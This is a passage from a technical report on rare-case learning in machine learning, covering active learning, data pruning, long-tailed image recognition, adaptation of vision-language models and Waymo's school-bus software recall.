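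Since q can't exceed 1, the saving can't exceed 1/p. The limit is a factor of 10,000 for a case that appears in one frame in 10,000, but only ten for a class that makes up a tenth of the data.

### Rules for choosing

The simplest rules pick the examples that the current model is least sure about. If a detector gives a score p for the presence of a person, its uncertainty is the entropy

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

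which peaks at 1 bit when p = 0.5. A score near 0.5 can mean that the model has seen too few similar examples, in which case a label should help. It can also mean that the picture is too dark or blurred for anyone to tell, in which case a label won't.

An ensemble, a group of separately trained networks, helps tell these apart. *Scalable Active Learning for Object Detection* (Haussmann, Fenzi and colleagues, 2020) describes a system at the chip company NVIDIA that takes the entropy of the networks' average score and subtracts the average of their individual entropies. If three of six networks give a score of 0.9 and three give 0.1, the result is 0.53 bits. If all six give 0.5, the result is zero, although the average score is 0.5 in both cases.

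Neighbouring video frames get similar uncertainty scores, so a list of the most uncertain frames tends to contain many near-copies. Diversity rules represent each frame as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and pick frames whose embeddings are far apart. In NVIDIA's test of selecting 10,000 images, the retrained detector reached an average precision of 69.7 with random images, 70.4 with the most uncertain ones, and up to 71.3 with rules that combined uncertainty and diversity.

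Engineers can also start from a known failure and retrieve the frames whose embeddings are closest to its own. With a vision-language model, which embeds images and text in the same space, they can instead search for a description such as "person lying in the road". Both methods can be very precise, but someone has to discover the failure first.

### What the rules overlook

Uncertainty rules work worst on confident errors. A detector that has hardly ever seen people on the ground may give such a person a score of 0.02, which has an entropy of only 0.14 bits. Huge numbers of ordinary frames will rank higher for labeling. An ensemble doesn't help if all its networks were trained on the same images of upright people and therefore agree.

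A retriever also misses some kinds of examples. Suppose half of the people on the ground are under blankets, and the retriever finds none of them. Engineers collect 1,000 examples of uncovered people and retrain the model, and its miss rate for uncovered people falls from 60% to 8%. If the new data doesn't help the model detect covered people, it still misses 60% of them, and its overall miss rate is 34%. A test set built with the same retriever would contain only uncovered people, so engineers would measure a miss rate of 8%.

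Labeling a random sample is a weak check for cases this rare. Covered people appear in one frame in 20,000, so a random audit of 10,000 frames has a 61% chance of containing none.

### Rare text at OpenAI

Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, measured how many more rare examples they found by selecting which data to label than by sampling at random. They were building OpenAI's filter for hateful, violent, sexual and other unwanted text. In a sample of user prompts, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% contained hateful threats.

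The active learning selection mixed random texts, texts that the current filter scored above a threshold, and texts that it scored close to 0.5. The experiment compared three rounds of this selection and retraining with three rounds that used only random texts. In each round, the filter scored 500,000 texts from real use, and annotators labelled about 2,000 of them. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the first two.

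| Category | Share of random texts | Share of selected texts | Labels per example, random | Labels per example, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 67 | 4 |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% | 210 | 10 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 1,100 | 54 |
| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.67% | 3,300 | 150 |

Across all eight categories, active learning found 10 to 22 times as many examples as random sampling did. This is far below the theoretical maximum for hateful threats, which is about 3,300 times as many. One reason for the gap is that each batch had to include texts chosen for all eight categories, as well as some random texts.

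The filter also improved more with selected texts than with random ones in every category. The size of the gain is doubtful for the rarest category, hateful threats, which would make up only about two of the 5,500 validation texts if the team drew them at random. Some subcategories still had very few examples after several rounds, so the team had a language model write more for annotators to label.

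### Pedestrians at night

Haussmann and colleagues first tested their system on about 850,000 images that people had already labelled. They trained on 100,000 of them, treated the rest as unlabelled, and added 200,000 in each round.

| Training images | Average precision, selected | Average precision, random |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 70.9 | 67.7 |
| 500,000 | 70.5 | 68.5 |
| 700,000 | 69.5 | 69.2 |
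| All | 69.0 | 69.0 |

The advantage shrank from 3.2 points to 0.3, mostly because the pool was running out and the two training sets had become nearly the same. Surprisingly, precision fell as the selected set grew, presumably because easier images diluted the hard ones. When the rule could pick the same image more than once, the detector reached 73.2 with only 402,000 different images. This fits the earlier argument that a larger share of rare cases in the training data helps even without new recordings.

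Comparing methods by the number of images labeled slightly overstates the advantage of active learning, because the images it selects can contain more objects to label. In one comparison, the selected images contained 4.8 million objects, while the same number of random images contained 3.7 million.

In a more realistic test, the team tried to improve detection of pedestrians and cyclists at night. An ensemble of eight networks chose 19,000 images from two million night-time frames, and human experts chose another 19,000 by hand. On test images from both selections, average precision for pedestrians rose by 3.3% with the ensemble's choice and by about 1% with the experts'. On test images from the experts' selection alone, the gains were almost equal, at 1.35% for the ensemble and 1.28% for the experts. For bicycles, the ensemble's gain was clearly larger even on those images, at 3.2% compared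 with 2.3%.

Much of the apparent advantage in detecting pedestrians therefore came from testing on the kind of image the ensemble had picked. The team compared its system with experts, not random sampling, and neither test set was a random sample of night driving, so the experiment can't show how much the miss rate fell on the road. On the team's older test set, the retrained detectors scored almost the same as the original, another example of how little rare cases affect an overall score.

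### Rare objects and hard objects at Waymo

A data engine that selects training data only by the model's errors may work poorly, because many errors come from objects that are hard to see. In *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining*, Jiang, Najibi and colleagues (2022) tried to separate such objects from rare ones. They trained a detector on a tenth of Waymo's public dataset. A second model estimated how common each detected object's features were, and annotators labelled the vehicles with the least common features.

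The budget was 1,268 tracks, about 3% of those remaining. Each track follows one object through a recording. Vehicles over seven metres long served as a proxy for rare objects. They made up 2.6% of tracks selected at random, 13.7% of those selected because the models in an ensemble disagreed on them, and 30.6% of those selected with the rareness model. Removing distant objects and those with few laser points from the ensemble's selection raised the share of long vehicles to 24.6%.

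Average precision on large vehicles was 0.355 with random tracks and 0.483 with the rareness model. The team also used the true labels to pick tracks that the detector had got wrong or detected with low confidence. This gave 0.341, slightly worse than random, because many of these objects were too far away or too well hidden for more labels to help. With twice the labeling budget and better automatic labels for the rest of the data, rareness mining reached about 0.61, about the same as a detector trained on all the human labels.

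Large vehicles are still hundreds of times more common than the surprises that worry safety engineers. The method also takes its features from inside the boxes the detector draws, so it never ranks a person the detector misses completely.

### Why academic results disagree

Many academic comparisons found that active learning had little or no benefit over random sampling. *Parting with Illusions about Deep Active Learning* (Mittal, Tatarchenko and colleagues, 2019) tested several rules for choosing which images to label on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten equally common classes. The best rule beat random sampling by 3.2 percentage points, but only when the networks trained without data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training pictures. With augmentation, all the rules were within 0.4 points of one another.

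Semi-supervised learning, which also trains on the unlabelled pictures, helped much more than the selection rules. With 5,000 randomly chosen pictures labelled, it did almost as well as the selection rules with 20,000. When annotators labelled only a few hundred pictures per round, no rule consistently beat random sampling.

In *Active Learning at the ImageNet Scale*, Emam, Chu and colleagues (2021) retrained only the last layer of a network and found that most active learning rules did worse than random sampling on ImageNet. The images selected by these rules kept coming from the same few classes. After one round, the most unbalanced set of labels had almost 12 times as many in its largest class as in its smallest. The team's own rule balanced the classes and matched the full dataset's accuracy of 81.2% with 71% of the labels. Random sampling with the same number of labels reached 80.7%,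 only half a percentage point less.

*Navigating the Pitfalls of Active Learning Evaluation* (Lüth, Bungert and colleagues, 2023) resolves part of the disagreement. The researchers compared rules for choosing which data to label on five datasets, with three label budgets each, and found larger gains where some classes were much rarer than others. BADGE, a rule that combines uncertainty and diversity, never did worse than random sampling, while other rules sometimes did. Better training settings helped as much as about five times the labels, so some published gains may only reflect poorly tuned networks.

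These results are to be expected, because a random sample from ten equal classes already contains plenty of each, and no selection rule can raise any class's share more than tenfold. Balanced benchmarks therefore provide little evidence about a case that appears in one frame in 10,000.

Lüth and colleagues also point out that a company would have to label a separate selection of data for each rule to learn which one works best on a new dataset. This would use up the labels it hoped to save.

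More recent papers test active learning more strictly. *The Role of Active Learning in Modern Machine Learning* (2025) first searches for the best combination of augmentation and semi-supervised learning on each dataset, using randomly sampled examples, and then tests whether active selection improves on it. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026) reports that results for random sampling differ by as much as 13% between studies with the same dataset and settings. Most of the gains described here are smaller than that, so a single run of random sampling is a poor baseline.

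*Stream-Based Active Learning with Cooperative Neural Networks for Data-Efficient Partial Inverse Design* (October 2026) reports a moderate but steady saving in an industrial case, a model for designing the channel that guides a car's window glass. To explain 96% of the variation in its data, the model needed 30,000 labels when examples were chosen at random and 15,000 when they were chosen by active learning. To explain 97%, it needed 40,000 and 20,000. It did not reach 98% with random sampling, even with 100,000 labels. Active learning reduced the largest errors but left the average error higher, at 0.063 compared with 0.050, a trade that a safety engineer might accept.

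### Can pruning beat a power law?

Pruning applies the same idea to data a company already has, ranking the examples and discarding the least useful before training. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, argued that with a good enough ranking, error could fall exponentially rather than as a power law.

Their theory concerns a perceptron, a very simple network that separates two classes with a flat boundary. With n random examples, its error falls as 1/n, because more and more of the examples lie far from the boundary and add nothing new. If the training set keeps only the examples nearest the boundary, each one adds useful information, and the error falls at least exponentially with the number kept.

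This requires the kept fraction to shrink as the pool grows. If engineers always keep the best 20%, for example, the error drops quickly at first and then returns to the 1/n law. The ranking must also be almost perfect. It comes from a rough first model, and if that model's boundary is tilted 10 degrees from the true one, keeping less than 24% of a large pool brings no further benefit. At 20 degrees the limit is 46%. Once the kept fraction reaches the limit, the error follows a power law again.

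In experiments on three image collections, error fell faster than a power law over the range the team tested. On ImageNet, the best rankings let the team discard about 20% of the images without losing accuracy, but most rankings did worse. All of them also worsened class imbalance, which the team had to correct. Discarding 20% of the data without losing accuracy is like having 25% more data, which cuts error by about 6% at a learning exponent of 0.3.

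Ayed and Hayou (2023), in *Data pruning and neural scaling laws*, explain why more aggressive pruning tends to fail. Keeping only the top-ranked examples changes the mixture of data, so the network learns a somewhat different problem. They prove that the resulting loss of accuracy can persist however large the pool is, while random pruning has no such limit. In practice, most rankings do worse than random pruning when they keep 30% or less of the data, the range where the exponential gain would have to appear. Reserving a tenth of the kept data for random examples helped in their tests, though they don't claim that this reliably beats random pruning or the power law. The exponential result therefore holds for a near-perfect ranking, which nobody has for ImageNet, let alone for road scenes.

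### What noisy labels do to the savings

In theory, choosing which examples to label can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. In the simplest case, a model has to find a single cut-off between 0 and 1, with every example below it negative and every example above it positive. Labelling a million random examples locates the cut-off to within about a millionth. An annotator who starts with a million unlabelled examples can instead label the middle one, discard the half that cannot contain the cut-off, and repeat. The error then falls exponentially with the number of labels, so twenty are enough, although someone still has to collect the million examples.

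One wrong label can send this search into the wrong half. Let η be the error rate of the best available model, counting disagreements with wrong labels as errors, and let ε be the additional error that engineers will accept. *Active Learning in the Non-Realizable Case* (Kääriäinen, 2006) proved that for some data any selection rule needs at least η²/ε² labels. *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, 2008) raises this minimum to the order of dη²/ε², where d measures how complicated the model's decisions can be. For the same data, random sampling needs on the order of dη/ε² labels. The table assumes that η = 2% and leaves out d and other constant factors.

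| Additional error ε | Random labels | Selected labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200 | 4 |
| 0.1% | 20,000 | 400 |
| 0.01% | 2 million | 40,000 |

Active learning needs fewer labels than random sampling by a factor of 1/η, here 50, at every level of additional error. But with either method, cutting the additional error tenfold still takes a hundred times as many labels.

These are worst cases. *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* (2010) notes that selection can do better under milder noise, for example when few examples have labels that are close to a coin toss. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014) adds that for one standard model of such noise, the known lower limits on the number of labels selection needs are always below the number random sampling needs. How much selection helps therefore depends on how reliable the labels are near the model's boundary, where many of the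 examples from the road will be distant or half-hidden people.

### A different constant or a different exponent?

Hutter's memorising learner, which fails only on situations it has never seen, shows what selection could achieve at best. Suppose a perfect rule sends a frame to the annotators only if it shows a new situation. After n frames the fleet has met about n^(1/s) situations, so the number of labels is m ∝ n^(1/s). The error is still proportional to n^(−(s−1)/s), and in terms of labels this becomes

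error ∝ m^(−(s−1)).

The exponent per label rises from (s − 1)/s to s − 1, while the exponent per recorded frame stays the same. A tenfold cut in error then requires the following increases.

| Zipf exponent s | Recorded frames | Random labels | Perfectly selected labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 times | 100 times | 10 times |
| 1.25 | 100,000 times | 100,000 times | 10,000 times |

Selection helps least where the tail is heaviest, because more of the frames show new situations. At s = 1.25, the first million frames contain about 85,000 different situations, roughly 60 times as many as at s = 2.

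In practice, a selection rule will miss some situations entirely. If the rule selects all the examples to label, those situations never enter the training set, and the error rate cannot fall below their combined probability. If a tenth of the examples are instead chosen at random, the error on the missed situations keeps falling, but only at the exponent of random sampling and with a tenth of the labels. Eventually those situations make up most of the remaining error, and the whole curve returns to that exponent.

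In practice, selecting which data to label mainly changes the constant in the error curve. With a very good selection rule and clean labels, error can fall more steeply per label for a while, but no rule for choosing among recorded frames improves the exponent per mile. Selection can still save a lot of money. A company with years of unlabelled recordings may find a thousand examples of a known failure for a thousandth of what labelling would cost with random sampling, but after that it has to wait for its cars to record more.

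## Accuracy on rare classes in image recognition

A company may have only a handful of pictures of a rare object, even after searching its recordings thoroughly. Image recognition researchers have measured for years how well a network learns such objects when it has thousands of pictures of other objects.

### The standard test

Researchers train a network on a collection of pictures with a few large classes and many tiny ones, usually one of three standard collections. They then test it on a balanced set, which has the same number of pictures from every class. Accuracy is the share of test pictures for which the network's top answer is right.

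| Collection | Training images | Classes | Largest class | Smallest class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-LT (objects) | 115,846 | 1,000 | 1,280 | 5 |
| Places-LT (scenes) | 62,500 | 365 | 4,980 | 5 |
| iNaturalist 2018 (species) | 437,500 | 8,142 | 1,000 | 2 |

iNaturalist's long tail occurs naturally. *Large-Scale Long-Tailed Recognition in an Open World* (2019) created the other two datasets by keeping only a sample of the images in larger collections.

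Researchers report accuracy separately for classes with more than 100 training images ("many"), 20 to 100 ("medium") and fewer than 20 ("few"). *Long-Tailed Recognition Using Class-Balanced Experts* (2020) reports that the 136 smallest classes in ImageNet-LT have 1.4% of the training images. They make up 13.6% of the balanced test set, so errors on them reduce accuracy far more there than on a test set with the same class proportions as the training data.

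### Why ordinary training neglects rare classes

In a classifier network, the layers before the last turn a picture into a list of numbers z, called the picture's features. The last layer gives each class j a score w_j · z + b_j, where w_j is a list of weights for that class and b_j is a constant. The network predicts the class with the highest score.

Over 90 training passes through ImageNet-LT, the largest class is the correct label 115,200 times and the smallest only 450 times. Nearly every picture belongs to another class and so pushes the smallest class's score down. The model also learns worse features for the smallest class, because its five pictures show little of how much an object's appearance can vary.

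*Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition* (Kang, Xie et al., 2019) found that classes with more training images end up with longer weight vectors. A class's score depends on both the length of its vector and how well the vector's direction matches the image's features. For example, if a common class has a vector of length 2 and a match of 0.5, it scores 2 × 0.5 = 1.0. A rare class with length 1 and a better match of 0.9 scores only 0.9, so the network picks the common class.

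### Six remedies

Resampling changes how often training uses each class. If class j has n_j images, training draws from it with probability proportional to n_j^q. Setting q = 1 keeps the original class proportions, and q = 0 makes every class equally likely. On ImageNet-LT with q = 0, each image from a five-image class appears about 23 times per pass through the data, while each image from the largest class appears about once in 11 passes. Kang and colleagues found that setting q = 0 raised accuracy on the few-example classes from 7.7% to 15.5% and lowered it on the many-example classes from 65.9% to 61.8%.

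Reweighting multiplies the loss on rare classes by a larger factor, without changing the mixture of training data. A variant called focal loss instead shrinks the loss on any picture the network already classifies correctly with high confidence. Kang and colleagues found that some of the methods of this kind with the best reported results were hard to reproduce.

Logit adjustment gives common classes a head start during training and removes it afterwards. If P(j) is the share of training images in class j and z_j now stands for the score of that class, the loss on a picture from class j is

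−log [ exp(z_j + log P(j)) / Σ_k exp(z_k + log P(k)) ].

The largest class in ImageNet-LT has 256 times as many images as the smallest, so its head start in training is ln 256, or about 5.5, which the network has to overcome to classify a picture from the smallest class correctly. In use, the effect is roughly to divide the probability an ordinary network would give each class by that class's frequency in the training data. If an ordinary network gives a picture a 90% chance of showing the largest class and a 10% chance of showing the smallest, the adjusted network gives the smallest about 97%. This figure is right if the two classes are equally common in use, but badly wrong if they are as unequal as in training.

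Kang and colleagues propose training the features and the classifier separately. They train the whole network on the natural mix of classes, then freeze the features and retrain only the last layer, sampling every class equally. This gave 27.4% accuracy on classes with few examples and 61.8% on classes with many. Sampling equally throughout training had lowered accuracy on common classes just as much but reached little more than half the accuracy on rare ones, apparently because it produced worse features. A simpler version skips the retraining and divides each of the classifier's weight vectors by a power of its length.

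Other researchers combine several expert networks. The survey *Deep Long-Tailed Learning* (2021) describes a method called SADE, which trains one expert for the long-tailed mixture of classes, one for a balanced mixture and one for the reverse of the long-tailed mixture. SADE then sets how the experts are combined for a test set whose mixture is unknown.

The sixth remedy is to generate the missing examples. *Feature Generation for Long-tail Classification* (2021) generates features, rather than images, for the rare classes and uses them to help train the last layer. Image generators can supply whole images instead, if they can depict the rare object correctly.

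### What the common classes lose

The table shows accuracy before and after Kang and colleagues rescaled the weight vectors.

| Collection | Training | Many | Medium | Few | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-LT | Ordinary | 65.9% | 37.5% | 7.7% | 44.4% |
| | Rescaled | 59.1% | 46.9% | 30.7% | 49.4% |
| Places-LT | Ordinary | 45.7% | 27.3% | 8.2% | 30.2% |
| | Rescaled | 37.8% | 40.7% | 31.8% | 37.9% |
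| iNaturalist 2018 | Ordinary | 75.7% | 66.9% | 61.7% | 65.8% |
| | Rescaled | 71.1% | 68.9% | 69.3% | 69.3% |

Accuracy on rare classes roughly quadrupled on the first two collections without any new pictures. Accuracy on common classes fell by five to eight percentage points. The gap between common and rare classes on iNaturalist was small from the start, perhaps because related species share many of the features a network uses to recognize them.

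Overall accuracy rose in all three cases, but only because the tests are balanced. If we weight the ImageNet-LT groups by their share of the training images, overall accuracy falls from about 59% to 56%. Chen and Su (2026), in *SciLT*, observed a much larger drop on chest X-rays, using a test set with the natural mixture of classes. Logit adjustment raised the average accuracy per class from 13.6% to 24.6%, but the share of all X-rays that the network classified correctly fell from 41.0% to 22.2%.

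Some methods avoid most of this trade-off. In results collected by *LIFT+* (2025), the expert method RIDE reaches 66.2% on ImageNet-LT classes with many examples and 36.5% on those with few. Kang and colleagues got 64.0% and 5.8% with ordinary training of a similar network. But the trade-off still remained as of July 2026. In *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026), retraining the last layer raised accuracy on ImageNet-LT classes with few examples from 38.2% to 45.1% but lowered overall accuracy from 51.0% to 49.4%, even on the balanced test set. On Places-LT, both figures rose.

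### Starting from a model trained on the web

All these remedies reuse the same few pictures, whereas a model already trained on other data brings in new information. CLIP, a vision-language model that OpenAI trained on pictures and captions from the web, classifies a picture by comparing its embedding with the embeddings of phrases such as "a photo of a cat". It can do this without training on the classes it has to recognize.

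Shi, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model*, tested several ways of adapting CLIP to ImageNet-LT.

| Use of CLIP | Many | Medium | Few |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 69.2% | 67.6% | 67.7% |
| Retraining all parameters | 82.2% | 73.9% | 53.8% |
| LIFT | 81.3% | 77.4% | 73.4% |

Without seeing any of the training images, CLIP was almost equally accurate on all three groups of classes. Retraining all its parameters lowered its accuracy on the few-example classes by 14 points, even with logit adjustment. Shi and colleagues found that full retraining changed the features so that new pictures of a rare class no longer resembled its training pictures closely enough.

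The paper's own method, LIFT, freezes CLIP and trains a small added module with 0.62 million parameters. It uses logit adjustment and sets each class's starting weights from CLIP's embedding of the class name, so even a class with five pictures starts with useful information. Without these two steps, the same module reached only 33.7% accuracy on few-example classes. Logit adjustment raised this to 61.7%, and using the class names then raised it further to 71.5%. Averaging predictions over several crops of each picture added the final two points.

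Progress since then has been slow. *LIFT+* simplifies the training. *CUE* (2026) adds a second loss that treats closely related classes as partly correct, so the network doesn't learn to suppress a rare class whenever it sees a similar common one. The table compares the three without averaging over crops.

| Method | ImageNet-LT, many / few | Places-LT, many / few | iNaturalist, many / few |
|---|---|---|---|
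| LIFT | 80.2% / 71.5% | 51.3% / 50.5% | 72.4% / 81.1% |
| *LIFT+* | 79.9% / 71.7% | 50.8% / 51.6% | 73.0% / 80.8% |
| *CUE* | 80.3% / 73.0% | 50.6% / 52.4% | 73.4% / 81.7% |

On ImageNet-LT, the gap between common and rare classes has shrunk from 58 points with ordinary training to about 7. On the other two collections, it has closed or reversed. But on Places-LT, these methods still get about half of the pictures wrong, in common and rare classes alike. All the results in the table start from the same medium-sized version of CLIP, which may now limit their accuracy. A newer model, *DINOv3* (2025), reaches 89.8% on iNaturalist 2021, a later collection of species photographs, with only a simple classifier trained on its features.

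There is also reason to discount the ImageNet-LT result, since the benchmark's rare classes are rare only because researchers left out most of their pictures. The web still has plenty of similar pictures, so CLIP's training data largely made up for the missing ones.

The benefit of adapting CLIP can vanish when the web has few similar pictures. Chen and Su found that adapting it helped with skin lesions and blood cells, but on chest X-rays it did worse than a small network trained from scratch. With logit adjustment, average accuracy per class on the X-rays was 20.8% for CLIP and 24.6% for the small network. Pictures built from laser or radar data may pose the same difficulty, since they look even less like ordinary photographs.

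### Rare on the web as well

Web data also has a long tail of rare concepts. Parashar, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models*, measured how often concepts appear in the captions of LAION, a public collection of web pictures. They had one language model list synonyms for each concept, searched the captions for them, and had another language model discard false matches such as "tiger shark" for the animal tiger. CLIP's accuracy is 60% to 80% on ImageNet as a whole but below 10% on more than ten classes, including the night snake.

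One study compared accuracy on the least frequent fifth of classes with accuracy on the rest, averaged over nine test collections. A model trained on 400 million captioned pictures scored 52.5% on the infrequent classes and 65.7% on the others. A model trained on two billion scored 58.4% and 68.6%. Five times the data narrowed the gap from about 13 points to about 10.

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, measured the relation more finely. They counted 4,029 concepts in the pretraining data of 34 models, and required a match in both the caption and the picture. Accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the count:

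accuracy ≈ α + β log₁₀(number of matching pictures).

This table gives average accuracy for two of the models.

| Matching pictures in pretraining | Trained on 12 million pairs | Larger model, 400 million pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.5% | 60.4% |
| 1–10 | 25.6% | 58.9% |
| 10–100 | 32.1% | 62.4% |
| 100–1,000 | 45.7% | 67.6% |
| 1,000–10,000 | 57.1% | 76.7% |

From the second row to the last, accuracy rises by about 10 points in the smaller model and 6 in the larger one with each tenfold increase in pictures. Over this thousandfold range, error falls from 74.4% to 42.9% in the smaller model and from 41.1% to 23.3% in the larger one, a learning exponent of about 0.08 for both. Parashar and colleagues' infrequent classes give nearly the same exponent when the data grows fivefold. At 0.08, halving the error on a concept takes almost 6,000 times as many pictures.

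These exponents are rough. The first two compare different concepts within one model, and the rare concepts may be inherently harder to recognise. The counts are also noisy. The larger model scored 60% on concepts for which the search found no pictures, so either the search missed many pictures or the model could recognise those concepts without them. However, the relation still held when the team removed the 50 million training pictures most similar to the test sets, and it appeared again with artificial pictures and captions.

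Udandarao and colleagues also built a test called "Let It Wag!" from 290 of the rarest concepts. OpenAI's largest CLIP model in the comparison scored 75.5% on ImageNet and 45.3% on the rare concepts. The best model tested scored 83.4% and 71.9%, so better models narrow the gap but don't close it. Part of the remaining gap may be due to difficulty rather than rarity, since many of the concepts are particular species or aircraft models.

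*Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) finds that Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL, two general-purpose models that handle images and text, recognise emotions better when the words for them are more common in books.

Some of the deficit is easy to repair. Parashar and colleagues replaced each class name with its most frequent synonym, such as "ATM" for "cash machine", and accuracy on infrequent classes rose from 52.5% to 56.9% without any training. The model had learned what some of these objects look like, but under another name. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) shows the model rare concepts more often during pretraining. The resulting model used half as many training samples as the standard method, and did better on rare concepts and almost as well on common ones.

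Collecting a balanced set of pictures from the web is harder. The training set for MetaCLIP, a successor to CLIP, has at most 20,000 pictures for each of 500,000 search phrases, but Parashar and colleagues report that more than half of the phrases yielded fewer than 50. The image generators of 2024 couldn't readily fill the gap either. When Udandarao and colleagues used generated pictures to search for real photographs of the same concept, the first result was correct 8 to 13 percentage points less often for rare concepts than for common ones.

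### Rare objects in driving scenes

A self-driving car has to locate objects in three dimensions as well as name them. nuScenes, a public dataset of city driving, has labels for many rare objects, but its standard benchmark omits some, such as strollers and debris, and merges others. It counts adults, children, construction workers and police officers all as pedestrians, and *Towards Long-Tailed 3D Detection* (2022) points out that adults dominate the resulting score. The paper proposes testing detectors on all the classes separately. Some of these distinctions affect how a car should drive. It should brake for a child and an adult alike, but it may also have to obey a police officer's signals.

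Distant or small objects return few laser points, which makes them easy to miss and hard to tell apart by shape. *FOMO-3D* (Yang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds two models trained on large collections of other images. One is OWLv2, the text-guided detector that the AIDE team used for comparison. It draws flat boxes on the camera image. The other model estimates how far away each pixel is. FOMO-3D uses these distances and the laser data to turn the flat boxes into three-dimensional ones, merges them with the boxes found by laser, and checks each candidate against the image features again. On nuScenes and a private set of highway recordings, it outperformed detectors trained on driving data alone. Yang and colleagues say that resampling and reweighting had only limited success on this task, often at the expense of common classes.

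*SemLT3D* (2026) uses language in a camera-only detector. On the nuScenes classes with the fewest examples, the detector's average precision is 10.2 points higher than BEVFusion's, a well-known detector that also uses laser data. As with the photographs, much of the gain on rare objects seems to come from knowledge that wasn't in the driving data.

### Rare cases inside a common class

None of these tests measures how well a detector finds people lying in the road, because such people belong to one of the most common classes in any driving dataset. Jiang and colleagues, who searched Waymo's data for unusual vehicles, warn that most methods for long-tailed data need to know how many examples each class has, and don't directly apply when rare examples share a label with common ones.

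Rebalancing by class could even make a model worse at recognizing unusual examples of common classes. With equal sampling of classes on ImageNet-LT, training uses each picture from the largest class about 11 times less often, including any that show the object in a strange position. If "pedestrian" were sampled less often in the same way in a driving dataset, the detector would be trained on fewer images of people lying on the ground.

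Web pretraining doesn't remove this weakness. In *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025), researchers edited pictures of objects by pasting in a small image of something that captions rarely mention together with the main object. CLIP's accuracy fell by up to 10%. A mattress on a motorway could have a similar effect, even if the web has plenty of pictures of each.

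Engineers can make people on the ground a separate class and then apply resampling and logit adjustment, as they would for any other rare class. But annotators first have to search the existing pedestrian labels for the few that belong in the new class.

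## When a data fix does not hold or breaks something else

Even after engineers find enough examples of a rare failure and retrain the system on them, the failure may continue on the road, or a new one may appear. Waymo's trouble with school buses is an unusually well-documented case of both.

### Waymo and the school buses

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025 a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus, then drove around its front and along its side while children were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, opened an inquiry on 17 October. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) calls it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened, partly because Waymo's cars were driving about two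 million miles a week.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the failure to one of its own updates. It said the cars already had features that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on.

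Waymo's engineers found this cause in October while investigating a rise in such passes. The company installed a fix on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November, ahead of its normal release schedule. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo said it believed the changes made its cars better than human drivers in these situations.

Austin's school district was not convinced, and on 20 November it asked Waymo to stop driving while children were boarding and leaving buses. Waymo refused. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports that by 1 December the district had counted 20 citations since the start of the school year. On 10 December Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the fix. In the filing, Waymo linked 12 citations to the faulty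 behaviour, the last on 14 November, and reported no collisions.

Further violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January brought Austin's total to 24, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026). In January the district again asked Waymo to stop driving on school-day mornings and afternoons, according to School Transportation News. Waymo told FOX 7 Austin that it had worked with the district to collect data on various light patterns and conditions and was reviewing what it had learned.

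The January violation had a different cause from the one in the recall. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal accident investigator, says that the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. It then queried a remote worker in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", although the lights were flashing and the stop arms were out, and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

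On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether an earlier fix was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after the fix was complete, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

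### Did the fix work?

The fix may have reduced the rate of failures even though most of the incidents came after it, because the period after it was much longer. About nine weeks passed between the faulty release reaching most of the fleet and the end of the repair, and about 50 more passed before NHTSA opened its query. Suppose the cars passed ten buses a week before the fix and two a week afterwards. They would have passed 90 before it and 100 after it, even though the fix cut the weekly number by 80%. School holidays and changes in fleet size also complicate the comparison. Outsiders can't calculate the two rates because the regulator treats the total number of incidents as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

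Austin's own counts are too small to show whether the citation rate fell. The district counted 20 citations in about the first 15 weeks of the school year and four in the next six weeks, about two of which were holidays. At the earlier rate, four weeks of school would have produced about five citations. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the rate runs from an 80% fall to almost a doubling.

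Waymo's report of no citations since March is stronger evidence. If the cars had kept receiving one a week, they would have had around 20 by November, even excluding the summer. Their behaviour around buses has probably improved a lot, unless they now avoid the buses or the districts record fewer violations. But several things changed between November and March, so it isn't clear which helped.

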